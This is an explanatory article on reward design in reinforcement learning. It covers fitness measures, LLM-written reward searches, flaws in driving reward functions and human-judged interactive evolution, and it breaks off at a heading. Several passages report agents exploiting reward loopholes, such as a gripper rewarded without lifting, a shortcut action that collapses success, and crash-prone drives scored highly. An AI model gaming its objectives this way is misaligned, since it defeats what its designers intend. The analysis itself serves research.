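# Human judgement as the fitness measure for learned behaviour in reinforcement learning

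## Reward functions, fitness measures and the search for a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a board game, a robot simulation or a virtual road. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many thousands of steps it gradually comes to favour actions that earn more reward overall. A person normally writes the formula that calculates the reward. A person also has to judge whether the agent has learned the right behaviour, because an agent can collect plenty of reward and still behave badly. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models to write the formulas. These models propose many candidates for one task, so there are many results to judge. When people judge them, human judgement acts as the *fitness measure* in the search for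 a good formula.

### Reward and fitness in one small task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automatic reward-design methods on a benchmark called BIRD. In an example from the paper, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. The arm's *policy* is the rule it has learned for choosing a movement in each situation. A *rollout* is one recorded run of that policy, from the starting pose until time runs out, and a judge often watches it as video. The *reward function* is the formula that gives the agent a number at every step of training. Here, its three terms reward moving the gripper close to the cube, raising the cube, and keeping it at the marker.

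An untrained arm moves more or less at random and would almost never lift a cube and keep it still for two seconds. If only the finished hold earned a reward, the reward would be zero at nearly every step and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add terms for earlier stages, such as reaching, even though only the hold matters in the end. They choose these terms mostly by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function this way.

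The fitness measure scores the finished policy. For the cube, the designer can run ten rollouts and count the successful holds, so eight successes give a fitness score of 0.8. A policy can collect reward without succeeding at the task. For example, an arm that rests its gripper against the cube but never lifts it receives the reaching term of the reward at every step and has a fitness score of 0.

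Training requires a reward at every step but a fitness score only once, at the end. A short run takes a million steps, so a person could not supply all the rewards, but they could judge fitness by watching ten videos of the learned behaviour.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this distinction a formal shape. Their interest was partly in animals. Evolution favours whatever leads to offspring, yet what drives an animal from moment to moment is hunger, thirst or curiosity, and they wanted a framework in which such indirect rewards make sense. They defined the best reward function as the one under which a learning agent reaches the highest expected fitness. Later papers call the task of finding it the reward design problem and write it, in essence, like this:

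R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

In the formula, R is a candidate reward function and A is the learning procedure, so A(R) is the policy produced by training on R. F is the fitness measure, and F(A(R)) is the fitness score of that policy. E is the expected value, an average over everything that varies by chance, such as the layout of the environment and the random choices during training. "Argmax over R" selects the candidate with the highest average score. R affects the result only through the policy it produces, so the formula does not require R to resemble F.

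Versions of the problem differ in what the fitness measure F covers. In the 2009 version, F scored the agent's whole lifetime, including its poor early performance, so slow learning directly lowered fitness. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system in which a language model writes the reward functions, applies F to the trained policy.

### The hungry–thirsty experiment

To show that the best reward function R can differ from the fitness measure F, Singh and colleagues built a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and neither moves during the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating satisfies hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. If the agent tries to eat while thirsty, the action fails. The fitness measure counts the steps on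 which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not add to it directly.

A candidate reward function was a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 such lists. They used each one to train agents in randomly drawn worlds with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action leads to. The obvious candidate, which rewards fitness directly by giving a positive number whenever the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly.

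| State of the agent | Paying for fitness directly | Best reward function found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | positive | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | the same positive number | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry for nearly all its life. While hungry, it receives a reward of -0.05 per step if it is thirsty and -0.01 if it is not, so drinking raises its reward by 0.04 per step, even though the fitness measure does not count drinking. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of exactly 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded being free of thirst so much that the agents ate too little.

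The best reward function can differ from the fitness measure because the learner is limited. A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an agent rewarded only for fitness would learn the fitness-maximising policy if it had enough time, a stable world and an algorithm sure to converge. Real agents have short lives and poor information. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and cannot see a worm until it stands on it. When it was rewarded one point per worm, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function mostly rewarded actions the bird had not tried recently, and under it the bird ate 408.7.

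Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied the limitation. They let the bird see the worm and changed how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, every reward function produced the same random behaviour. With eight or more steps, rewarding the bird for worms was already optimal. A better reward function helped at depths between these, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

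So R* depends on the learner. Booth and colleagues tested how much it does on their own version of the hungry–thirsty grid. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained under them kept themselves fed, then changed the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 means the same order). A reward function copied from a successful project may therefore work badly with a different algorithm.

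They also gave the grid to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, who had an hour to design a reward function and train an agent. Of these, 53% submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and gave a hungry but not thirsty agent 0.3 per step. Under that reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The participant had ranked the individual states sensibly but overlooked that reward accumulates over time.

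### One round of a reward search

Singh and colleagues could test every candidate reward function on their list because each consisted of only four numbers. A reward function for a robot arm is a short program, and there are too many possible programs to list. A *reward search* instead proposes a few candidates, trains policies under them, judges the policies, and revises the most promising candidates.

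*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one actual round, with Eureka as the method and a simulated arm that has to press a button:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes eight reward functions as Python code.
2. **Train.** Each one trains its own policy from scratch for a million steps.
3. **Judge.** The benchmark reports how often each policy succeeds. The best manages 89%, the worst 0%.
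4. **Select.** The search keeps the best reward function and drops the other seven.
5. **Revise.** The language model receives statistics on how the winner's terms (for reaching, pressing and centring) changed during training, and writes a revised version for the next round.

In the paper's main comparison, most methods run five such rounds of eight policies each, producing 40 trained policies and 40 fitness scores per task.

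Many searches keep several reward functions rather than only the best one, and the terms for describing them come from evolution. The *population* is the set of reward functions in the search at one time. *Mutation* makes a new reward function by changing one part of an existing one, such as the weight on the lifting term. *Crossover* combines parts of two existing reward functions into a new one. *Selection* uses the fitness scores to decide which reward functions stay. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), a language model performs both mutation and crossover on reward programs.

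Any error in the judging passes straight into the selection. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a search for reward functions that help agents through grid puzzles with keys and doors, using the average success rate over training as the fitness score. The three finalists from an evolutionary optimiser had scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, on three training runs per task. On ten fresh runs per task all three fell, to between 0.50 and 0.60. Metoyer's reading, offered after the fact, is a winner's curse: whoever keeps the highest of many noisy scores keeps some luck along with the merit. (The finalists of a plain random search, which had started lower, all rose.)

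A fitness score also cannot account for anything that never happens during the search. The reward function that Metoyer selected from the optimiser rewarded the agent for meeting a set of internal needs, and it helped on a puzzle the search had not used. Metoyer then added a free action to one of the original puzzles that reset those needs and gave the reward immediately. The average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14. No rollout in the search had contained that shortcut, so the fitness scores could not penalise the reward function for it.

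### Turning comparisons into scores

A fitness score can start as a comparison instead of a number. It is hard to say whether a rollout deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10, and two people may use the scale differently. It is usually easier to say which of two rollouts is better. A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement that one of two rollouts is better or that they tie.

The *Bradley–Terry model* connects such judgements to scores. Zermelo published it in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. Each item has a hidden strength, a positive number. If policy A has strength a and policy B has strength b, then

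P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths a = 3 and b = 1, judges should prefer A in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 give the same prediction. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) uses a common variant in which each item's score is the logarithm of its strength, so the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores. Here the difference is ln 3, about 1.10, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.10) is again 75%.

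In practice, nobody knows the strengths, so they have to be estimated from the comparisons. If A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with B, the strengths that make this record most likely have a ratio of 3 to 1. Suppose B also beats a third policy, C, two times out of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both records, and the model now predicts that A would beat C in 6 out of 7 comparisons, about 86%, although no one has compared them. People therefore need not judge every pair, but this relies on one number per policy accounting for everything the judges like about it. Small samples also cause problems. If A had won all 20 comparisons with B, the best-fitting ratio would be infinite. The Elo ratings of chess rest on a similar idea but adjust the scores after each comparison.

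### The source of the fitness score

In some fields, the fitness measure F is easy to obtain. In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) use language models to write reward functions for agents that route data between satellites. Their simulator measures how much data arrives per second, so comparing reward functions on this measure requires no human judgement. Agents trained with the better of their two searched reward functions delivered about 1,410 megabits per second, against 1,452 with one written by experts. F is also easy to measure in the hungry–thirsty grid, where it is the number of steps on which the agent is fed.

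Behaviour in the same grid is harder to score when the goal is to satisfy a person. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for the grid, and the standard was a domain expert's preferences rather than their own. Booth and colleagues concede that their own method needs a known performance metric and that specifying one is hard in many settings. Hazra and colleagues go further and argue that for a task such as driving, writing a good F is about as hard as writing R. A reward search still needs a score for every policy it trains, which leaves open where F comes from.

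## Autonomous driving and the difficulty of writing a fitness measure

The researchers who built REvolve, the search in which a language model mutates and combines reward programs, argued that for some tasks a reward search goes round in a circle. Their target was Eureka, which needs a fitness measure F before it can start. The argument has three steps:

1. A reward search needs a fitness score for every policy it trains, so somebody has to supply F in advance.
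2. For a task like driving, F has to turn everything that matters about a drive into one number. The same demand makes the reward function hard to write.
3. Anyone who could write such an F could write a good reward function with about as much effort.

If all three steps hold, automating the reward function saves little work, because the hard part is then writing the fitness measure F. This is the chicken-and-egg problem of reward search. REvolve avoids it by having people compare videos of the trained policies, so nobody has to write F as a formula.

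The third step has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, a good F would itself serve as the reward function. The hungry–thirsty grid counts against this, since agents rewarded directly for fitness did badly there. In the weak version, F and the reward function may look quite different, but most of the work in writing either one is deciding what counts as good behaviour. Driving is a fair test of the weak version because people do it every day and still find good driving hard to define.

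### What a formula for good driving has to contain

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that a formula for driving might have to account for: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. These matter to different people, including passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and the weight given to each varies by region. The researchers found no established method for telling whether one formula serves those people better than another.

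These difficulties all apply to a fitness measure as much as to a reward function. Knox and colleagues add one that affects only the reward function. Much of a drive's value becomes clear at the end, when the car has or has not arrived, so a learner gets little guidance along the way.

The researchers then tried to write three of the eight terms, starting with progress, which looks easiest. The obvious formula is the share of the route covered so far, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. But it gives the same average, 0.5, to a car that always stops exactly halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather ride with the service that cancels, and most commuters would probably agree. A better formula would have to account for what a passenger could do at each possible drop-off point, which depends on whether they were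 going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

Obeying the law is harder to measure because the penalties for breaking it include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, which have no common unit. A collision count would also miss part of the passengers' experience, since a driver who brakes late can frighten them even when the car was never in danger. Passengers could rate each ride, but such ratings are biased, and Knox and colleagues suggest that whether somebody uses the service again may be more informative.

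Once the terms are chosen, the designer has to combine them. Most designers add them up with weights, although a simple sum can't express a requirement such as "arrive, and don't hit anything". Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, and were surprised by how many outcomes already have a price. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would remove the arbitrary weights, but somebody would still have to put a price on a frightening approach to a red light.

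Regulators use simpler measures. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement occurs whenever the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver who takes over often will make the car look worse on this measure but may make it look better on miles per collision. These measures are easy to write because each covers only two of the eight items, distance and a count of one kind of bad event, and leaves out most of what people care about in a drive.

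### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues also examined the reward functions that researchers had used, drawing on 19 publications about reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and six came from respected venues closer to the car industry. They picked ten of the 19 arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the researchers for details the publications left out.

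They applied up to eight "sanity checks" to each reward function. Failing any of the first four in the table reveals a fault in the formula, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a style of driving instead of an outcome, with no safeguard | 13 of 19 clearly rewarded a style, 2 more arguably |
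| Preference order | The worse of two drives gets the higher total | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The formula accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The agent learns bad behaviour that the formula rewards | One mild case |
| Missing terms | The formula ignores an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant terms | The formula counts one outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the formula to make the agent perform better | 8 of 8 groups that described their process |
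| Incomplete description | The paper omits details of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

*Shaping* means adding reward for behaviour that usually goes with good results, to speed up learning. The driving papers rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. Shaping can also discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping mentioned such a guarantee. In one of them, a racing agent stuck to the middle of the track and so missed the fastest line, and its designers recognised that their reward term had caused this.

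For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crashing car scores higher under the reward function published with CARLA, an open simulator of city driving. The function awards 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car earns about 500 points and the parked car earns nothing.

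Only two of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison ranked the crash below the parked car. For those two, the next check was how often a car could crash and still score better than one that stays put. One of them, for crossing a junction, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits out the 20 seconds allowed at an open junction loses 1 point. Ignoring the small time penalty in the other cases, a policy that crashes on 18% of its crossings averages 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 10 = −0.98, nearly the same as waiting. The function therefore scores any policy that crashes less often than that above staying put.

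The strictest of the nine was the other one, and it would still approve of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that group's record. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, and they say it should not be held to real-world standards.)

These weak penalties have a reasonable defence. An unskilled agent crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty can teach it that staying still is best. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

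In the reward design problem, a reward function only has to produce a good policy, so one that undervalues crashes could be defended on the grounds that it might still train a careful driver. This defence requires a separate fitness measure to catch the cases where it doesn't. Most of the closely studied papers with shaping compared their policies on measures other than total reward. Knox and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward function. It also means that the researchers needed a standard for good driving that their reward function did not supply.

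### Trial and error as a search by hand

All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions described much the same manual search. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, adjusted the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues also report, from experience and conversation rather than a survey, that researchers doing such work often judge the trained policies by impression. In those cases, human judgement was already the fitness measure, though nobody recorded it as a score.

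They have two main complaints about the routine. It changes the definition of the task to suit one attempt at solving it, and it may produce a formula that works only for the algorithm and length of training used while designing it. But they accept changing the formula when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is. This exception matters for F because a designer who has to see unwanted behaviour to learn what they want cannot write a complete F before the search begins.

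Overfitting was only suspected until Booth and colleagues tested for it in a study of 30 people designing rewards for the hungry–thirsty grid. The participants were 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each received $40, and the top ten received a $10 bonus. Participants chose the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the reward function, and tried an average of 4.1 reward functions before submitting one.

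Booth and colleagues then retrained agents on all the reward functions each person had tried, using three standard algorithms regardless of which algorithm the person had used. They counted the final choice as overfitted if one of the person's rejected reward functions clearly beat it on at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them rejected a reward function under which agents using one of the algorithms were fed for 138,092 steps over the whole of training, and submitted one under which they were fed for 1,031.

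Some cases were less dramatic, and the test was easy to fail. The threshold for "clearly" was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode. A loss on any one of the three algorithms counted as a failure, even if the participant had never meant to use that algorithm. So the 68% shows that people's choices often transfer badly to other algorithms, but not that two-thirds of them chose badly for their own algorithm.

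The wrong reward functions are stronger evidence, because the test for them didn't depend on how well a particular agent learned. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it kept the agent as well fed as the best policy for the real task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. With a longer walk between the two, the best policy under some of the reward functions was to stay at the water, a flaw that a designer who had watched only the easier layout would have had no reason to suspect.

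This result also weakens the third step of the chicken-and-egg argument. The grid's fitness measure, F, takes one line to write, but more than half of the participants failed to write a reward function that expressed the goal, even though they knew what it was. Writing F was clearly much easier than writing the reward function.

The participants could also have rewarded the agent only for being fed, since each of the available algorithms could learn from that reward function, but 97% of them added something to it. With two of the algorithms, it was the best of the 107 reward functions that Booth and colleagues compared. Singh and colleagues had found it a poor choice, but with a different learner and a much longer life for the agent. A good F can sometimes serve as the reward function, though even experienced people may not think to use it that way.

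### A driving fitness measure written by hand

Driving has no simple fitness measure like counting meals, but REvolve still needed one to run an automatic version of its search and to report results on a fixed scale. The car drives through a town in AirSim, a detailed driving simulator, and should keep going for 1,000 steps at a sensible speed without hitting anything.

The formula scores the car at a single moment, using three facts:

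- **Collision.** If the car has hit something, the score is −1.
- **Speed.** The speed score is 1 between 8 and 11.5 metres per second, or about 29 to 41 kilometres per hour. Outside that range it falls steadily, reaching 0 at 4.5 and at 15 metres per second.
- **Path.** The path score is 1 if the car is within half a metre of its planned path, and it falls to 0 at one metre.

As long as the car hasn't crashed, its score is the average of the speed and path scores. Penalties replace this average if the car goes slower than 2.5 or faster than 15 metres per second, or strays more than four metres from the path.

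Two hypothetical drivers are on a street with parked cars. Driver A slows to 6 metres per second and moves 0.7 metres off the planned path to leave some room. A's speed score is 1 − 2/3.5 = 0.43 and the path score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.60, which gives 0.51 overall. Driver B jerks the steering wheel from side to side while staying within half a metre of the path, and keeps stamping on the accelerator and the brake, so that the speed swings between 8 and 11.5 metres per second. B scores a perfect 1.00, although few passengers would choose to ride with B.

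B does so well because the fitness measure has no term for smoothness. REvolve clearly treats smoothness as part of the task, since the expert-written reward function it uses for comparison penalises erratic steering. That reward function also has a term for keeping at least six metres from obstacles ahead. The fitness measure doesn't, so a near miss doesn't lower the score. But a car that stops for a pedestrian loses at least half its score for as long as it stands still.

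These gaps affected the expert-written reward function too. The designers weighted its four terms (position, smoothness, speed and distance from obstacles) by trying different combinations and keeping the one with the highest fitness score. Equal weights scored 0.603, while the best combination scored 0.653 and gave smoothness a weight of 0.76, the second largest of the four. Since the fitness measure ignores smoothness, that weight can only have been selected for its side effects on speed, position and collisions. A different weight that made the ride more comfortable and changed nothing else would not have affected the score.

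Someone could write a better formula. REvolve was designed to have people do the judging, so there was little reason to perfect the formula, and one imperfect attempt can't prove that a good one is impossible. But a better formula would need a term for smooth steering, one for the distance to the car in front, and an exception for stopping when traffic requires it, each with its own weight. The expert-written reward function already has the first two terms. As the fitness measure improves, writing it becomes more like writing the reward function, which is the result to expect if the weak version of the argument is right.

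### How a short drive can score 0.68

The published results show another problem. REvolve took the best reward functions from its searches and used them to train new policies in places the searches had not covered. One of these was busier, with several cars manoeuvring around the agent, and a full drive again lasted 1,000 steps. The last column of this table recalculates each reported score by multiplying it by the share of the drive completed.

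| Driver in the busy setting | Reported fitness score | Average steps completed, of 1,000 | Score × share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Policy from REvolve's reward function | 0.68 | 135 | 0.09 |
| Policy from Eureka's reward function | 0.57 | 99 | 0.06 |
| Policy from the expert-written reward function | 0.48 | 71 | 0.03 |

The human driver finished every drive and scored 0.75. The policy trained with REvolve's reward function scored 0.68, even though it lasted less than a seventh as long.

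The explanation depends on how the scores for single steps are combined into a score for the whole drive, which the driving formula does not specify. No step can score more than 1, so a car that lasts 135 steps can collect at most 135 points, which is an average of 0.135 over the 1,000 steps of a full drive. The reported score of 0.68 is therefore possible only if the average covers roughly the steps that the car actually drove.

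With that kind of average, ending the drive early barely lowers the score. A car that scores 0.69 on each of 134 steps and then crashes, for −1, averages 0.68, about 0.01 less than it had before the crash. The steps it never drove don't count, while a human who keeps going has to deal with the remaining traffic and probably loses points whenever it slows them down.

The error does little harm to the ranking in this table, because the four drivers come out in the same order by score and by steps completed. But a search could easily find a policy that the error ranks too high. For example, a policy that scored 0.90 on each of 49 steps and crashed on the 50th would average 0.86 and beat the human. The reward functions also may not explain all of the short drives. REvolve's designers suspect that the policy's image-processing component sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

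An easy fix is to divide by the full 1,000 steps. This gives roughly the figures in the last column, which separate the human from the rest. A stricter rule would give 0 to any drive that ends early. REvolve used such a rule for another task, in which a simulated humanoid has to run. The humanoid's fitness score is its average forward speed over 1,000 steps, or 0 if it falls. In the busy town, that rule would give nearly every learned drive a 0, so a search would have almost no differences in score to select on. Anyone tightening a fitness measure therefore has to consider how good the current policies are, much as a reward designer has to consider what the agent can already do.

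### Tasks with a checkable outcome

The argument is much weaker when a task has an outcome that a simulator can check. REvolve also trains a simulated hand to open a door, and the fitness measure for that task is very short. The score is 0 if the door stays shut. If the door opens, the score is 1 when the hand takes 50 steps or fewer, falling linearly to 0.5 when it takes the full 400. Nobody has to weigh a good grip against a smooth turn of the latch to write this measure.

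The same formula would be a very poor reward function. An untrained hand, with 30 joint positions to control, would earn 0 on nearly every attempt, like the arm rewarded only for holding up the cube. The expert-written reward function for the door therefore has terms for the distance between palm and handle, how far the door has swung, and the speed of the joints, plus three bonuses of different sizes as the door opens wider. The fitness measure doesn't need all these hand-chosen numbers because it only has to detect success, not guide the agent towards it.

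The third step of the argument is therefore false for the door. The fitness measure F is easy to write, but few people can write a good reward function at the first attempt, so a search that uses F to find one saves work. The same is true of routing data between satellites, where the simulator measures how much data is delivered.

A sparse F, one that is 0 for almost every attempt, does make the search harder. If none of the candidate reward functions produces a hand that opens the door, all of them score 0, and the search has no basis for choosing which to revise. It then depends on the language model to propose at least one that works. This is still much easier than learning from F step by step, because the search needs only one success among a handful of trained policies, while an untrained agent would have to succeed through random movement.

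The running humanoid is between the door and the car in difficulty. Its speed and falls are easy to measure, so F is short, and it is adequate if speed is the only aim. But F can't distinguish a natural stride from a flailing one that is equally fast. If the humanoid should also look right when it runs, F again lacks the part that is hard to write. Whether the argument applies can therefore depend on the purpose as well as the task. For a car on an empty test track, where the only aim is to complete a lap quickly, a stopwatch and a check for leaving the track may be enough.

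They aren't enough on a public road, where the weak version of the argument holds up well. That version applies to tasks where no instrument measures the result and success depends largely on how the task is done, or on trade-offs between things that people value differently. Even then, people may find it easy to judge a drive that they could not score with a formula. Knox and colleagues rely on this in their preference check, which works because nearly everyone can say that a parked car is better than a crash, even if they could not put a number on either.

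## Interactive evolution and learned reward models

Engineers used people as fitness measures long before language models could write reward functions. In *interactive evolutionary computation*, a program breeds candidates by mutation and crossover, and a person chooses which ones survive. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) reviewed about 250 papers on the method and defined it as evolutionary search in which a human user replaces the fitness function.

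Interactive evolution goes back to 1986, when the biologist Richard Dawkins used a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs. Each figure had genes that set the number and angles of its branches. Dawkins picked a figure, the program drew mutated copies of it, and Dawkins picked again. Insect-like shapes emerged, although nobody had written a formula to measure how much a figure looked like an insect.

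Interactive evolution suits tasks in which people can recognise a good result but can't easily produce one. In one experiment that Takagi describes, people adjusted three lights to give a computer-generated woman a particular expression or mood. Interactive evolution significantly helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but did not significantly help experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights themselves.

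### Robots that children chose

Most early work concerned pictures, music and product design, but Takagi also covers 14 papers on control and robotics. In one project, children bred Lego robots. A small neural network in each robot turned sensor readings into movements, and the evolutionary program varied the strengths of the network's connections. In each generation, the children watched nine robots and chose the ones that moved best, and the program bred the next nine from them. The robots moved in ways the children found interesting after five to seven generations, by which point the children had judged at most 63 robots.

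No benchmark measures whether a movement is interesting, so the children's choices both guided the search and determined whether it had succeeded. The goal was forgiving because many different movements would have satisfied them. Takagi says that interactive evolution in general only has to reach the right area, not a single best point, because users can't tell similar results apart. A robot that has to reach one particular spot in a maze has less room for error.

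Other researchers used the method to plan the path of a robot arm that hands things to a person. An industrial arm should take the shortest or quickest path, which is easy to measure. An arm that works beside people should also avoid frightening them, and only the person next to it can judge that. The same difficulty arose with the car that brakes late at a red light.

### How many judgements a person can make

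Takagi calls user fatigue the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution. A computer can run thousands of generations, but a person normally gives up after 10 or 20. Each generation also has to be small, because the candidates must fit on a screen. One drawing program shows 20 pictures at a time, so a person would have to look at 400 pictures to complete 20 generations.

Videos are harder to judge than pictures. A person can take in 20 pictures almost at a glance but has to watch rollouts one or two at a time and remember the earlier ones. If each rollout lasts 30 seconds, watching a generation of 20 one at a time takes ten minutes, and 20 generations take more than three hours.

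Researchers tried to make each judgement easier. People cannot reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a 100-point scale, so one group used five or seven levels instead, which users found significantly less tiring. The coarser scores slowed the search, but only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human judge would have stopped anyway. Another group had users compare animations in pairs in a knockout tournament. Eight candidates need only seven comparisons, but the tournament reliably identifies only the winner, because the second-best candidate may lose to the best in the first round.

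A reward search needs far fewer judgements because its policies also improve through training between judgements. A typical search in the BIRD comparison involved 40 policies, fewer than the children may have watched. A Lego robot's network changed only when the program bred a new generation, so all of its progress depended on the children's choices.

### Predicting the judge

A more ambitious remedy for fatigue is to learn a *surrogate model* of the judge, which uses the scores a person has already given to predict the scores of candidates the person hasn't seen. One system that Takagi describes predicted scores for 200 candidates and showed the user only the ten it rated highest. The simplest predictors assumed that candidates with similar parameters would get similar scores.

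This assumption often fails. In a drawing of a face, a small change to the eyebrows or mouth affects the impression much more than an equal change to the hair. People also judge candidates relative to others in the same generation, so a 4 from an early generation and a 4 from a late one may mean different things. One display that sorted candidates by predicted score worked well in simulation, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue.

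In a project with a small wheeled robot called Khepera, a user watched the robot avoid obstacles and shone a light on its sensors whenever it did something wrong. The program built a model of the user from these signals, and the model then replaced the user as the judge while evolution continued.

### Preference-based policy learning

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, developed a surrogate that learns from rankings of robot behaviour. They had in mind swarms of robots, where an expert may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do. Such an expert can't write a reward function or demonstrate the task, but can still say which of two attempts was better.

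The method repeats four steps:

1. **Demonstrate.** The robot runs one policy for the expert.
2. **Rank.** The expert places it among the policies shown earlier.
3. **Learn.** The program fits a surrogate that agrees with the rankings as far as possible.
4. **Self-train.** The robot tries out new policies by itself, scores them with the surrogate, and selects one to demonstrate next.

The surrogate needs a suitable description of each policy. A policy here is a neural network with 121 weights, and a tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up somewhere else entirely. Akrour and colleagues therefore describe what the robot does. The program groups similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands into *sensorimotor states* and records the share of time the robot spends in each. The surrogate's score is a weighted sum of these shares:

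J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

Here μ₁ is the share of time in the first state and w₁ is the weight the program has learned for it. Suppose that there are just two states, driving along a wall and spinning on the spot. Policy A drives 60% of the time and spins 40%, policy B drives 20% and spins 80%, and the expert prefers A. The program looks for the smallest weights that put A one point ahead. They are 1.25 for driving and −1.25 for spinning, which gives A a score of 0.25 and B a score of −0.75. A new policy that drives 90% of the time scores 1.00, although the expert has never seen it. (With many rankings, the program may miss some of these margins at a cost, since no set of weights may satisfy them all.)

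A surrogate like this can't measure the value of anything new, because a state that no demonstrated policy has visited has a weight of zero. The program therefore adds a bonus for policies that differ from those the expert has seen, and adjusts the bonus depending on how often new demonstrations are improvements.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a maze using eight short-range infrared sensors, which gave the same readings everywhere away from the walls. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations with the surrogate, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly. Between demonstrations the robot tested 70 policies, so it ran more than 2,500 trials that the expert did not have to watch. The advantage disappeared when the program fitted the surrogate to the network's weights instead of to the behaviour.

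The "expert" in these experiments was a rule that ranked a policy higher if it came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The results therefore show how many judgements a surrogate can save when the judge is consistent, but not how well it works when the judge is a tired person who changes their mind.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved the choice of which policy to demonstrate. Many sets of weights fit the same rankings, and the new method takes all of them into account. Under each set, it scores a new policy at its own predicted value or that of the current best, whichever is higher, since the expert would keep the current best if the new policy were worse. The program demonstrates the policy with the highest average score, using an approximation that is fast enough to compute. A policy that will probably be worse than the current best can therefore still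 be worth showing if it might be much better. On two standard tests, driving a car up a hill and a simulated cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

### From a learned fitness measure to a learned reward

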